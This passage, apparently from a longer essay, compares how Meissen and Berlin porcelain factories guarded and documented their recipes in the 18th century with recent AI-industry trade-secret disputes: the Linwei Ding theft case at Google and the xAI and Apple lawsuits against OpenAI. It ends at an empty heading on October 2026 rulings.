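Hoym's dealings with Lemaire were central to the accusations that led to a search of his Dresden house in 1731, according to Koller's *Lotto 1737* (2016), an auction catalog entry. Hoym lost his offices, and Lemaire went to jail for a while before Saxony expelled him. Mallalieu adds that Hoym was eventually sentenced to life imprisonment for treason. But Kühnel, who worked from the Dresden files, writes in *Selbsttötung in der ‚Öffentlichkeit‘* that Hoym escaped the trial by hanging himself in Königstein fortress in April 1736.

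None of this shows that Hoym or Lemaire bought recipes. Their fraud depended on Meissen making the porcelain, and a French factory that could make the same copies would have hurt their business. After Hoym's death, the Saxon court printed several thousand copies of a decree listing his offenses. According to Kühnel's summary, it accused him of disobedience, enriching himself at the treasury's expense and secret correspondence at home and abroad, but not of selling the arcanum. The court wanted to make him look as bad as possible, so it had a reason to mention any leak it knew of, though it might have preferred to keep a leak quiet.

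Lemaire's order led to new recipes at Meissen. Zumbulyadis, Uffelman and Fuchs (2024), in *Scandal at the Albrechtsburg*, tested several of the pieces with a portable X-ray device that identifies the elements in a surface. They linked all the colors to special recipes that Höroldt, the painter who had come from Vienna with Stöltzel, introduced for the copies. Nothing shows that these were the recipes that leaked, though a buyer in Paris might well have wanted them.

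The French probably gained little from whatever the arcanist sold, because they had no suitable kaolin for another thirty-seven years. A color recipe might have been useful sooner, but the factory that became Sèvres did not exist until around 1740.

### Meissen puts its recipes in books

In 1711 Meissen forbade its workers to write down the composition of the paste. In 1731 the board instead ordered the arcanists to write their recipes in "books of arcana" that belonged to the factory. It also forbade them to keep notes of their experiments at home and required the notes to stay in a secret closet at the factory.

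Klein explains that the board had come to see personal secrecy as a privilege that made betrayal easier and encouraged unjustified claims for money. The board also increased the number of arcanists to four, in case one of them died.

Höroldt lost more independence than anyone. Meissen credits him with a palette of 16 colors by 1725, and until 1731 he had worked as an independent artist with his own equipment and artisans. The board now made him an inspector, turned his artisans into state employees, and required written reports and a notebook that belonged to the factory. He may have been in no position to object. Mallalieu says Hoym and Lemaire's associate Huet had pressed him into painting the removable marks.

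Höroldt's written color recipes for the Lemaire copies are still in the archive, so Zumbulyadis and his colleagues could compare them with the porcelain almost three centuries later. The archive now holds about 10,000 color formulas.

The reform took the recipes away from the arcanists and gave them to the management, even though the head of the management, Hoym, was at the center of that year's scandal. A later director could simply tell a clerk to copy the recipes, which Hoym could not have done before 1731 because the board did not have them.

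### Berlin's directors ask for their own recipes

Frederick II of Prussia bought the Berlin factory from a bankrupt merchant in 1763. By the 1780s it had about 400 workers, but its secrets still depended on a few men. The first arcanist was a sculptor, Ernst Heinrich Reichard. His assistant, Theodor Gotthilf Manitius, was an accountant. An instruction of 1763 provided for Manitius to learn "all parts of the secret to make true porcelain" from Reichard, who died the next year. Manitius took his place. Without that instruction, the king might have lost the recipe within a year of buying the factory.

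Frederick otherwise let his arcanists keep their secrets, and the factory's archive contains no written recipes or reports of experiments from before 1786. Frederick died that year, and Friedrich Anton von Heinitz, the minister in charge of Prussian mining, became responsible for the factory. In April 1787 Heinitz set up a board of four, including himself, which voted on technical as well as commercial questions. Its members needed to know what was in a paste to vote sensibly on changes to it.

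Heinitz had examples to follow. He had been responsible for Meissen when he worked for Saxony and knew about its 1731 reform. He had also spent about a year and a half in France, where Macquer's results at Sèvres belonged to the state, so he was not allowed to keep his recipes secret.

On 2 June 1787 Friedrich Philipp Rosenstiel, a mining official on the board, asked the factory's longtime director, Johann Georg Grieninger, to quickly hand over the papers containing "the so-called Arcanum". A week later, after repeated requests, Grieninger sent some information about the paste and conceded that it was incomplete. For the colors he first sent only a list of ingredients. Copies of recipes followed in late June, but these also seem to have been incomplete and inaccurate. Klein thinks Grieninger hesitated to break with a tradition of secrecy he had long respected.

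The older experts gave the board even less. Klein presumes that Manitius claimed a right to secrecy. The second arcanist, the physician Johann Schopp, was less reluctant but would not tell everything he knew. Klein's evidence is mostly that the board's detailed records contain no recipes or reports by any of the arcanists or color makers who were already there.

Some of these men may have been unable to write an accurate recipe even if they had wanted to. Inspectors later found that the color laboratory lacked good balances, many of its materials were impure, and workers sometimes took substances out of vessels with their bare hands. Someone working this way could make a good purple without knowing the exact proportions a board would need.

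### Klaproth and Bergling work out the colors again

On 4 July 1787 the board appointed Rosenstiel, Schopp and the chemist Martin Heinrich Klaproth to inspect the color laboratory. Klaproth, the most famous chemist in Germany, did not work for the factory, so he had to swear an oath of secrecy. The order described the preparation of the colors as one of "the secrets of the Manufactory," which meant the color makers no longer owned it.

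The committee was supposed to finish by October, but its report took almost two years, and Schopp dropped out. In December 1787 the board decided to train its own people, partly to avoid trouble "in the case of deaths or other changes." It found Friedrich Bergling, a Berlin apothecary. Klaproth tested him with eight questions about chemical substances and judged him skilled but weak in the scientific part of chemistry. He recommended that Bergling attend lectures, study textbooks and do practical work in the laboratory, keeping a notebook. Heinitz hired Bergling in January 1788.

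In 1789, one of Bergling's first duties as a full laboratory worker was to repeat and study every operation in the color laboratory. That June he was still asking for a share of the work that an older colleague, Riedel, did himself, including the gold, purple, violet and two of the blues. Riedel apparently did not want to teach him, but had passed on some information. Klaproth and Bergling combined it with Grieninger's and ran trials until they could reproduce the factory's colors.

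The committee's report of 22 June 1789 contained eighteen recipes, fourteen for colors and four for the fluxes that helped the colors melt onto the glaze. Each listed the ingredients and quantities, with some information on tools and methods. Klaproth added where to buy the purest materials. By April 1791 Bergling had written up forty recipes, after many more trials varying the proportions and techniques.

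The factory therefore needed almost four years to document colors, most of which it was already making. Klaproth and Bergling could use its laboratory, raw materials and partial recipes, and they could watch at least some of the work. A rival with only a stolen list of ingredients would presumably have needed longer. The comparison isn't exact, because Bergling was also learning chemistry and the two men were trying to improve the colors as well as reproduce them.

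Bringing in an outside chemist also weakened secrecy, because academic chemists, unlike arcanists, made their reputations by publishing. By 1789 the committee had found a way to decorate porcelain with platinum, which kept its luster better than silver. Klaproth showed samples to the Royal Prussian Academy of Sciences and published the technique in its journal. Klein mentions no complaint from the board, so it may have approved.

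### The rule of 1791 and the deaths of 1797

On 26 May 1791 the king issued a new rule for the factory's staff. The arcanists had to report regularly to the board and notify it in writing of any change to their recipes. They also had to test raw materials, see that the workers followed the proportions in the recipe book, and report on their experiments. The rule put them in charge of the colors as well as the paste. Meissen had once tried to protect its recipe by dividing it between two men, but Heinitz wanted each arcanist to understand the whole process and relied on written records in case he lost an arcanist.

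Bergling had already started to learn about the paste. In January 1791 he reported chemical analyses of clays from four deposits, including Passau. An analysis turned part of an arcanist's judgment of a new clay into figures that Bergling could report and others could use.

Bergling became an arcanist in June 1793 at 400 thalers a year. At the Höchst exchange rate, this was about half what Brunswick had offered Benckgraff forty years earlier. Bergling may have had less bargaining power because the board already had his recipes.

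In 1795 the factory began selling cheaper "sanitary dishes," so called because their glaze contained no poisonous lead. Bergling had invented the paste with Johann George Roesch, who had also trained under the new system. The dishes fired at a lower temperature, in parts of the kilns that had stood empty, and revenue rose significantly over the next ten years. This is the best evidence that sharing knowledge helped the factory improve its products, though two arcanists of the old kind might have had the same idea.

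The reform's first real test came in 1797, when Schopp died in June and Bergling died unexpectedly on 26 August. Manitius had died the year before. Under the old system, the factory might have lost the recipes for its paste and colors within a few months. Instead, it had the recipe book; Roesch, who had already succeeded Schopp; and a new laboratory assistant, Georg Frick.

### Richter keeps his recipes to himself

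Heinitz filled Bergling's post in December 1797 with Jeremias Benjamin Richter, who had studied under Immanuel Kant and would soon be one of the best-known chemists in Europe. Richter claimed the old right to personal secrecy. The archive contains many orders telling him to report to the board and hand over his recipes, but he did not comply. When the board offered him extra money for them, he took it and still told the board nothing. After he died in 1807, nobody could find his recipes.

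The rule of 1791 was still in force, but the board had no good way to make Richter obey it. It could have dismissed him, but then it would have lost the recipes anyway, along with a famous chemist.

At least the loss was limited to what Richter had added. By 1792 Bergling had made a yellow from uranium, which Klaproth had discovered only three years earlier, and had described the color in a report. Frick, who had risen from laboratory assistant to director, drew up the factory's list of colors, which still included a uranium yellow in 1838.

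### A blue that stayed secret

Berlin also has a recipe that may never have leaked. In 1779 Frederick II ordered the color makers to imitate *bleu mourant*, or "dying blue," a pale blue that Sèvres had made since the 1750s. He appointed the chemist Franz Carl Achard to supervise them, and Achard swore secrecy, as Klaproth did later. In January 1780 the king announced that Achard had produced several samples. In 1784 the factory used the color on a new dinner service for the king.

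According to a 2007 exhibition handbook that Klein cites, the factory still uses this recipe and keeps it secret. That would mean the recipe has stayed secret for 227 years, far longer than Meissen kept its paste from Vienna. The claim deserves some caution because an old secret is good publicity for a porcelain factory, but nothing contradicts it.

The blue was easier to keep secret than the arcanum, and its recipe may have stayed secret largely because nobody had much reason to steal it. It was one color among dozens, and a rival could sell porcelain without it. A rival who wanted a pale blue could look at someone else's and experiment for a few months, as Berlin had done. Today an X-ray device like the one Zumbulyadis and his colleagues used would probably identify the main coloring elements from a plate.

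### The cost of a written copy

Some illustrative numbers show what a factory gained and risked by spreading its knowledge. Suppose that each person who knows a recipe has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in any year, and that each arcanist has a 5 percent chance of dying. Suppose also that a surviving arcanist can always train a replacement within the year, so the factory loses the recipe only if all its arcanists die in the same year. With *n* arcanists and no written copy, the chance of losing it within ten years is

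1 − (1 − 0.05^*n*)^10

| Who has the recipe | Chance of losing it within ten years | Chance that nobody leaks it in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One arcanist | 40% | 90% |
| Two arcanists | 2.5% | 82% |
| Four arcanists | Under 0.01% | 67% |
| Two arcanists, plus a book that only they can read | Almost none, barring fire | 82% |
| Two arcanists, plus a book that four board members can also read | Almost none, barring fire | 55% |

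A second arcanist is well worth the extra risk of a leak. Adding two more does little to prevent the loss of the secret and makes a leak considerably more likely, so on these numbers Meissen's increase to four looks excessive, unless the factory needed the extra two for the work.

A written recipe need not make leaks more likely if nobody else reads it. The Elector of Mainz did something like this at Höchst, where he kept Löwenfinck's recipe under seal. But a sealed recipe would not have helped Heinitz, who wanted his board to use it to make decisions and his chemists to improve it. Most of the added risk came from letting more people use the recipes, which also gave Berlin its new colors and cheap dishes.

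Some leaks were worse than others, though the table treats them all as equal. An arcanist who left for another court took his skill with him, but he might misremember some of forty recipes. Someone who copied Berlin's recipes would have had the exact quantities and Klaproth's list of suppliers, but might not have known how to manage the kiln. Klein describes no such theft at Meissen or Berlin. If there was one, the factory might never have found out, because copying a book leaves the original in place. Google later had the same difficulty with an engineer who copied its internal files.

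## The Google engineer who copied AI files: the Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files for about a year, starting in May 2022. Google found out at the end of December 2023, after he had resigned. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, though the judge threw out the espionage convictions that August.

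### Plans for a supercomputer

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers, where thousands of chips work together to train AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he helped make graphics processing units (GPUs) run efficiently. Google buys GPUs from another company and also designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Ding's job gave him permission to see confidential information about the whole system.

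The indictment sorts the stolen trade secrets into seven categories. Three cover TPUs: the parts of the chip, the machines built around it, and the software that manages them. Two cover Google's GPU machines and their software. The last two cover a custom network card, which moves data quickly between machines, and its software.

None of these categories includes model weights or instructions for training a particular model. Ding took the documents by pasting their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, a method that would not have worked for weights. If a computing cluster is something like a porcelain kiln, he took the equivalent of the kiln drawings that Tiemann sold to du Paquier in 1718.

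### Two companies in China

Ding uploaded the first files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. Just over three weeks later, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, emailed him about a job as chief technology officer. The job paid 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent almost five months in China from late October 2022 and joined meetings with Rongshu's investors while still working for Google.

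By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was its chief executive. Zhisuan proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips, similar to his work at Google. MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investment program, agreed that November to invest in exchange for 7 percent of the company. Ding did not tell Google about either job.

The copying seems to have followed his career plans. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded roughly 50 of the trade-secret documents around the time Rongshu hired him, and a second batch around the time he founded Zhisuan. They also said he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers. A November 2023 Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip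 platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

### How Google found out

Google had guards, cameras and badge readers, and software that monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Ding avoided being caught immediately by converting his pasted notes to PDFs before uploading them, so the software did not detect the original files leaving.

He was less careful on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. Google noticed within six days. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave Google. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies, but did not mention the files he had uploaded earlier.

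Someone had scanned Ding's badge at his Google building that same day, although he was in China. He had asked a former intern to do this so that he would appear to be at work. This was risky because Google's security system was designed to raise an alert if an employee's badge and internet connection were in different places. The indictment doesn't mention one.

Ding had signed a statement, as Meissen's workers had sworn an oath, but it gave Google little protection. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing on 14 December. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he did it after swearing that he had nothing left.

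Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. It then cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

The copying had therefore gone unnoticed for about nineteen months, including almost eight months after it stopped. Google had been recording the evidence all along, but apparently did not look at it closely until a public sales pitch gave it another reason to suspect Ding. The upload on 2 December should probably have prompted a closer look. If Google had searched his older activity on 8 December, it might have stopped him before he downloaded the files.

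### How many files?

Published totals of what Ding copied range from 105 to 14,000, mainly because sources count different things. The number of known files also grew after the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), which contained only four counts. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the fullest figures, which come from the trial.

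| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | Confidential files in the original charges, March 2024 | US Department of Justice |
| More than 1,000 | Confidential files in the expanded charges, February 2025 | US Department of Justice |
| 1,255 | All the documents Ding transferred, according to the government at trial | Courthouse News |
| About 14,000 | Pages in those 1,255 documents | Courthouse News |
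| 105 | Documents that the government said contained trade secrets | Courthouse News |
| More than 2,000 | Pages of confidential information containing trade secrets | US Department of Justice |
| 7 | Categories of trade secrets, each charged once as theft and once as espionage | US Department of Justice |

The 2,000 pages presumably make up the 105 documents, an average of about 19 pages each. Bloomberg Government's report on the opening statements refers to 14,000 files, which is probably a mistake for 14,000 pages. On these figures, about one in twelve of the documents Ding took became the basis for a charge.

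### Were they really secrets?

Ding's lawyers did not deny that he had copied the documents, but they argued that the documents were not trade secrets. To qualify, information must have value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. The lawyers argued that the documents met neither condition.

Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) describes evidence that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, and that some carried no confidentiality notice. The defense said that nobody seemed to understand the company's labeling system, and in opening statements had cited a cartoon marked "Confidential." This broad access is hard to reconcile with the indictment's claim that Google restricted the trade secrets to people whose work required them, though both could be true of different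 documents.

A secret that 160,000 people can read is not very safe, even if they are loyal. Suppose each has only a one in 100,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. By the formula used earlier for Meissen, the chance that nobody leaks it that year is 0.99999^160,000, or about 20 percent.

The defense pointed out that Google had published some of the technology in patents. It compared the information to one piece of a complex puzzle and said the real value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on building its systems. Porcelain recipes were also worth little by themselves, but princely courts still paid for them. Prosecutors responded by citing expert witnesses who said the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years.

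The jury had to mark which documents it considered trade secrets. After about three hours of deliberation, it convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. The law still protected Google's trade secrets despite the company's loose access rules.

### Theft or espionage?

American law distinguishes theft of trade secrets from economic espionage by whom the thief means to benefit. Theft of trade secrets requires that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent controlled by one. The maximum sentence is ten years per count for theft of trade secrets and fifteen for economic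 espionage.

Before the trial, Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria refused. Courthouse News reported his view that the law doesn't require foreign government sponsorship or disclosure, only that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit.

The difficulty was that Ding's uploads of the trade secrets ended in April 2023, while the evidence connecting him with the Chinese government came from that autumn. In November he circulated a presentation that cited national policies on AI. In December he applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, saying that his product would help China match international levels of computing power. A Zhisuan memo of 14 December described plans to sell services to government agencies and state-controlled universities.

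Prosecutors tried to close this gap in two ways. First, they said a jury could infer that Ding had planned to work with the state from the start. Chhabria called this a "real stretch" at a hearing in June, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Second, they argued that Ding stole the files again when he downloaded them in December 2023, when he was already courting the government. Chhabria doubted that a person could steal the same documents twice by moving them to another device. He also thought prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a separate theft.

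On 29 June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files (order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he found no evidence from the trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give anyone in it the secrets. By late 2023, Chhabria wrote, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government."

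That last distinction is debatable, because a government that buys a useful computing service presumably benefits from it. The timing is a stronger reason for the acquittal. Even if Ding's plans in December amounted to an intent to benefit the state, they are weak evidence of what he wanted when he was copying files the previous spring.

### A year less a day

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The restitution roughly equals thirteen months of the salary Rongshu had offered him.

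The Justice Department is appealing Ding's espionage acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says that Ding is appealing his conviction. If the government wins its appeal, he could face a much longer sentence.

Ding was not deterred by the sentence given to Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving-car engineer who got 18 months in August 2020 for stealing Google's trade secrets as he left for Uber. Prosecutors had urged prison as a deterrent, Rosenblatt (2020) reported in *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he served any of it, and Ding began copying files from the same company sixteen months later. One case can't show how many other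 engineers considered taking files and decided against it. But Ding's punishment is shorter than Levandowski's original sentence, and someone who expects to be safely in Beijing before anyone notices may not give either sentence much weight.

The US government has also punished the companies that stood to gain. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that the sanctions froze any assets they had under US jurisdiction and barred Americans from investing significantly in them. The stated reason for including MiraclePlus was its investment in Zhisuan, and the finding does not establish that MiraclePlus itself took anything from Google. The sanctions may deter investors more than the prison sentence deters engineers, since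 a fund with many other companies to protect now has a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

### Did anyone build anything with the files?

There is no public evidence that anyone used the files Ding copied. His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them. Prosecutors emphasized what the files would have allowed him to do, but did not point to a working system based on them. Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

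Zhisuan would have needed much more than the files. To use the TPU designs, it would have had to find a manufacturer able to make advanced chips. The GPU documents were more practical, because it could buy GPUs and Ding had worked on the software for them. But at an assumed price of $25,000 each, ten thousand GPUs would have cost $250 million, not including a building or electricity. Ding would also have needed colleagues who understood the parts of the system he had not worked on. Prosecutors told the jury that he wanted more than his own "knowledge and experience could get him."

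Google locked Ding out five weeks after his pitch in Beijing, and the FBI then seized his devices, so we can't know from this case what he would have achieved with a few more years and enough money. The files may still have helped him raise money. Prosecutors said that when potential investors asked for more technical detail, Ding uploaded more of Google's documents. The State Department found that Zhisuan "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, which could be true even if the only benefit was MiraclePlus's money.

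## Engineers who changed employers: the xAI and Apple lawsuits against OpenAI

Ding went to trial because he had copied files. An engineer who leaves Google and goes straight to a rival with only what she remembers has usually done nothing illegal, even if her experience is worth more than all 1,255 documents Ding copied.

### What a departing engineer may take

American law lets people use their general skill and experience wherever they work. It doesn't let them take an employer's files, and a specific secret still belongs to the old employer even if they have memorized it. An engineer may use her sense of what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong, but not the exact mix of data that her last employer found to work best. The line is hard to draw in practice because she developed that sense on her last employer's training runs, and she may not remember which of her habits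 came from a trade secret.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court if someone improperly acquires, discloses or uses its secrets. But the Act forbids judges to keep someone out of a new job merely because of what they know.

California goes further and has voided almost every noncompete agreement since 1872. In these contracts, an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Employers in some other states can argue that a former employee could not do the new job without using their secrets, a theory called inevitable disclosure. The trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler points out that California's courts reject this theory because it would amount to a noncompete the employee never signed. An engineer in San Francisco can join a competitor in the same city, whereas Augustus would not let Böttger leave Saxony even after freeing him.

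Britain allows noncompetes if they are no broader than the employer reasonably needs. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had put some of its British staff under six-month noncompetes and some senior researchers under year-long ones, while continuing to pay them. Google said it used them selectively. In November 2025, the British government began consulting on whether to limit or ban noncompetes. The consultation closed in February 2026 and did not itself change the law.

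A waiting period protects knowledge better when the knowledge goes out of date quickly. If what a researcher knows loses half its value every *h* months, a wait of *w* months leaves a fraction 2^(−*w*/*h*) of it. A year's wait therefore leaves a quarter of the value if the half-life is six months, and 71 percent if it is two years. A lab's plans for its next model probably go out of date quickly, so a paid year off could protect them well. Skill in finding new settings lasts much longer, so waiting would do little to keep it from a rival.

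### Eight departures from xAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in quick succession. Nearly all went to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft*. On 24 September xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal source code and other confidential information.

The most serious allegations were about Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped train xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI had already sued him separately, alleging that he took its secrets in July 2025, after he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold $7 million of xAI stock (Reuters, 2025). Judge Rita Lin, who handled both cases, issued an early order barring Li from communicating about generative AI with anyone who worked for OpenAI or with its suppliers and customers. The order was to last until xAI confirmed that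 he no longer had any of its confidential information.

While in force, this order restricted Li at least as much as a noncompete would have, even though the state bans noncompetes. But to get the order, xAI had to present a judge with allegations about particular information, and the order would end once that information was gone. A noncompete would have applied to Li even if he had taken nothing.

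OpenAI says Li never worked for it. In June, Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI's separate suit against him was still pending and that he denied wrongdoing.

### Why Judge Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI

Lin first dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI did not "point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead pointed to eight employees who left around the same time. xAI alleged no facts showing that OpenAI had induced them to steal, or that they had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. Daily Journal quotes her as allowing that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees," but OpenAI was the only defendant.

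At this stage of a lawsuit, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Lin found that even if people had taken something from xAI, the company had given no good reason to hold OpenAI responsible. She did not decide whether anyone had taken anything.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI asked to pause the case for six months while it investigated, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. She refused on 9 March, saying xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

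xAI's new complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and in other training that follows a model's initial training on text. Li understood these methods. OpenAI, on this theory, knew that its next ChatGPT update could not match Grok 4 at complex reasoning and wanted to know how xAI had done it.

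Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. She wrote that asking candidates about their past work was routine, and that if it counted as encouraging theft, employers could be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work." xAI also did not show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. The first page of his slides was labeled "confidential," but Lin did not think this was enough to show that they knew, according to the law firm MBHB's *Apple v. OpenAI*.

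The ruling makes sense as a rule about hiring, since no company could choose engineers without asking what they have done. But it also makes it easy for recruiters to learn more than they should, by asking an open question and letting the candidate decide how much to reveal. The laser scientists Collins interviewed answered visitors' questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. They weren't hoping for a job, though, and a candidate who wants to impress the interviewers has good reason to reveal a lot.

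Employers can still face legal action over information they obtain in interviews. In April 2026, another federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction in a dispute between two companies that label data for AI developers. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reports that the judge barred the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying information they had allegedly obtained while interviewing and then hiring one of the plaintiff's employees.

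If xAI's case had gone forward, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls this one of the thorniest questions in the field. Nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers whose training method produced them, whereas a chemist can find feldspar in an old Viennese teapot. xAI would have needed OpenAI's internal records, which a plaintiff normally gets only after the court allows its complaint to proceed. A company might lose in the same way even if its secrets had reached a rival through a job interview.

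### What Apple alleges

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, concerns consumer hardware, not model weights or training methods. It is still relevant because it describes in unusual detail how secrets might move with people a rival hires. No court has ruled on Apple's allegations.

The suit names two former Apple employees, along with OpenAI and io Products, a hardware startup that OpenAI bought in 2025 for about $6.5 billion. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) describes the first, Chang Liu, as an electrical engineer who worked on the iPhone for eight years and left for OpenAI in January 2026. Apple alleges that he kept a work laptop and used a login bug to access its shared network folders. Over several weeks, while developing hardware for OpenAI, he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, some about unreleased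 products. Apple also alleges that he told a colleague he was recruiting how to copy files without alerting Apple's security team.

The second, Tang Yew Tan, spent twenty-four years at Apple and ran product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. He co-founded io and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he emailed himself information about its suppliers before he left. It claims he later asked candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell." One candidate replied that he hadn't known they could take parts from the office. Apple also says that Tan and his colleagues gave new hires an internal Apple document describing the company's security checks on departing staff, so they knew what to expect before they resigned.

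Some of the knowledge may have reached OpenAI through a supplier. Apple alleges that OpenAI had one of Apple's manufacturing partners use a secret metal-finishing technique, letting the partner believe that Apple had agreed. Apple's suppliers, unlike Meissen's glass cutters in Bohemia, have to know how to make the parts, so Apple can't keep that knowledge inside its own buildings.

By Apple's own account, OpenAI confirmed in November 2025, two months before Liu arrived, that it had finished its first prototype. OpenAI therefore did not need anything he took to get that far. Tan had been working on the hardware since 2024, and OpenAI had also engaged Foxconn, Luxshare and Goertek, all of which already worked for Apple. OpenAI could have learned a good deal about making devices from experienced designers and manufacturers without anyone copying a file.

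On 3 August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least eleven more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* quotes Apple as calling this "misappropriation at the organizational level." xAI's case failed because xAI had little to allege about OpenAI's own conduct. Apple addresses that weakness with this wording, and it accuses a senior OpenAI executive and describes written instructions to candidates.

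### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the same day in a public post, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), and denied that it had or wanted any of Apple's secrets. It said that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. It also published messages between Liu and people at Apple, and argued that Apple employees had asked him to help find the information he was accused of accessing.

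The messages do show Apple staff relying on Liu after he left. Five days after his last day, a former colleague asked him about a shipping decision and said he could ask several other people, "but you are the best." In February, the colleague asked about an old design choice and complained that Liu should have noted the details on the circuit diagram. Liu joked that now nobody would ever know why it was there. In March, he answered another question by explaining which folder to look in and whom to ask. Apple still had the files but had lost the person who knew what they meant, much as Berlin would have if its arcanists had died before 1787.

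The messages are less convincing as a defense. Although they explain why Liu was still discussing Apple's products and why a colleague was copying material from his account in January, they don't explain why he would need to download dozens of files himself, if he did.

The two companies also disagree about a warning in February. Apple said in its complaint that it had written to OpenAI about its concerns and never heard back. OpenAI says that Apple's lawyers emailed the wrong person after confusing two surnames. The emails in OpenAI's post fit neither account very well. Apple's lawyer wrote to OpenAI's general counsel under a subject line about former Apple employees keeping confidential information. A few minutes later, he mistakenly sent the general counsel a second email, meant for one of those employees, thanking him for a phone call. The general counsel replied to Apple's in-house lawyers,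 complaining that the lawyer was lying about having spoken to him. Apple's lawyer apologized, and by OpenAI's account nothing more happened for five months. OpenAI is probably right that Apple did not raise its specific allegations then, but the subject line should have prompted OpenAI to ask about them.

OpenAI's other main argument is that Apple was careless. It says former employees often keep access to Apple's files without wanting it, because Apple fails to shut off their accounts. In a filing on 31 August, quoted in Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026), it said Apple "cannot use its own sloppy procedures to blame others for its own mess." If a court agreed, the information might not count as a trade secret, though a similar argument failed in Ding's case. Apple can also point to the protections it describes, which include confidentiality agreements,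 access controls, staff training and exit procedures, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

### The rulings of October 2026

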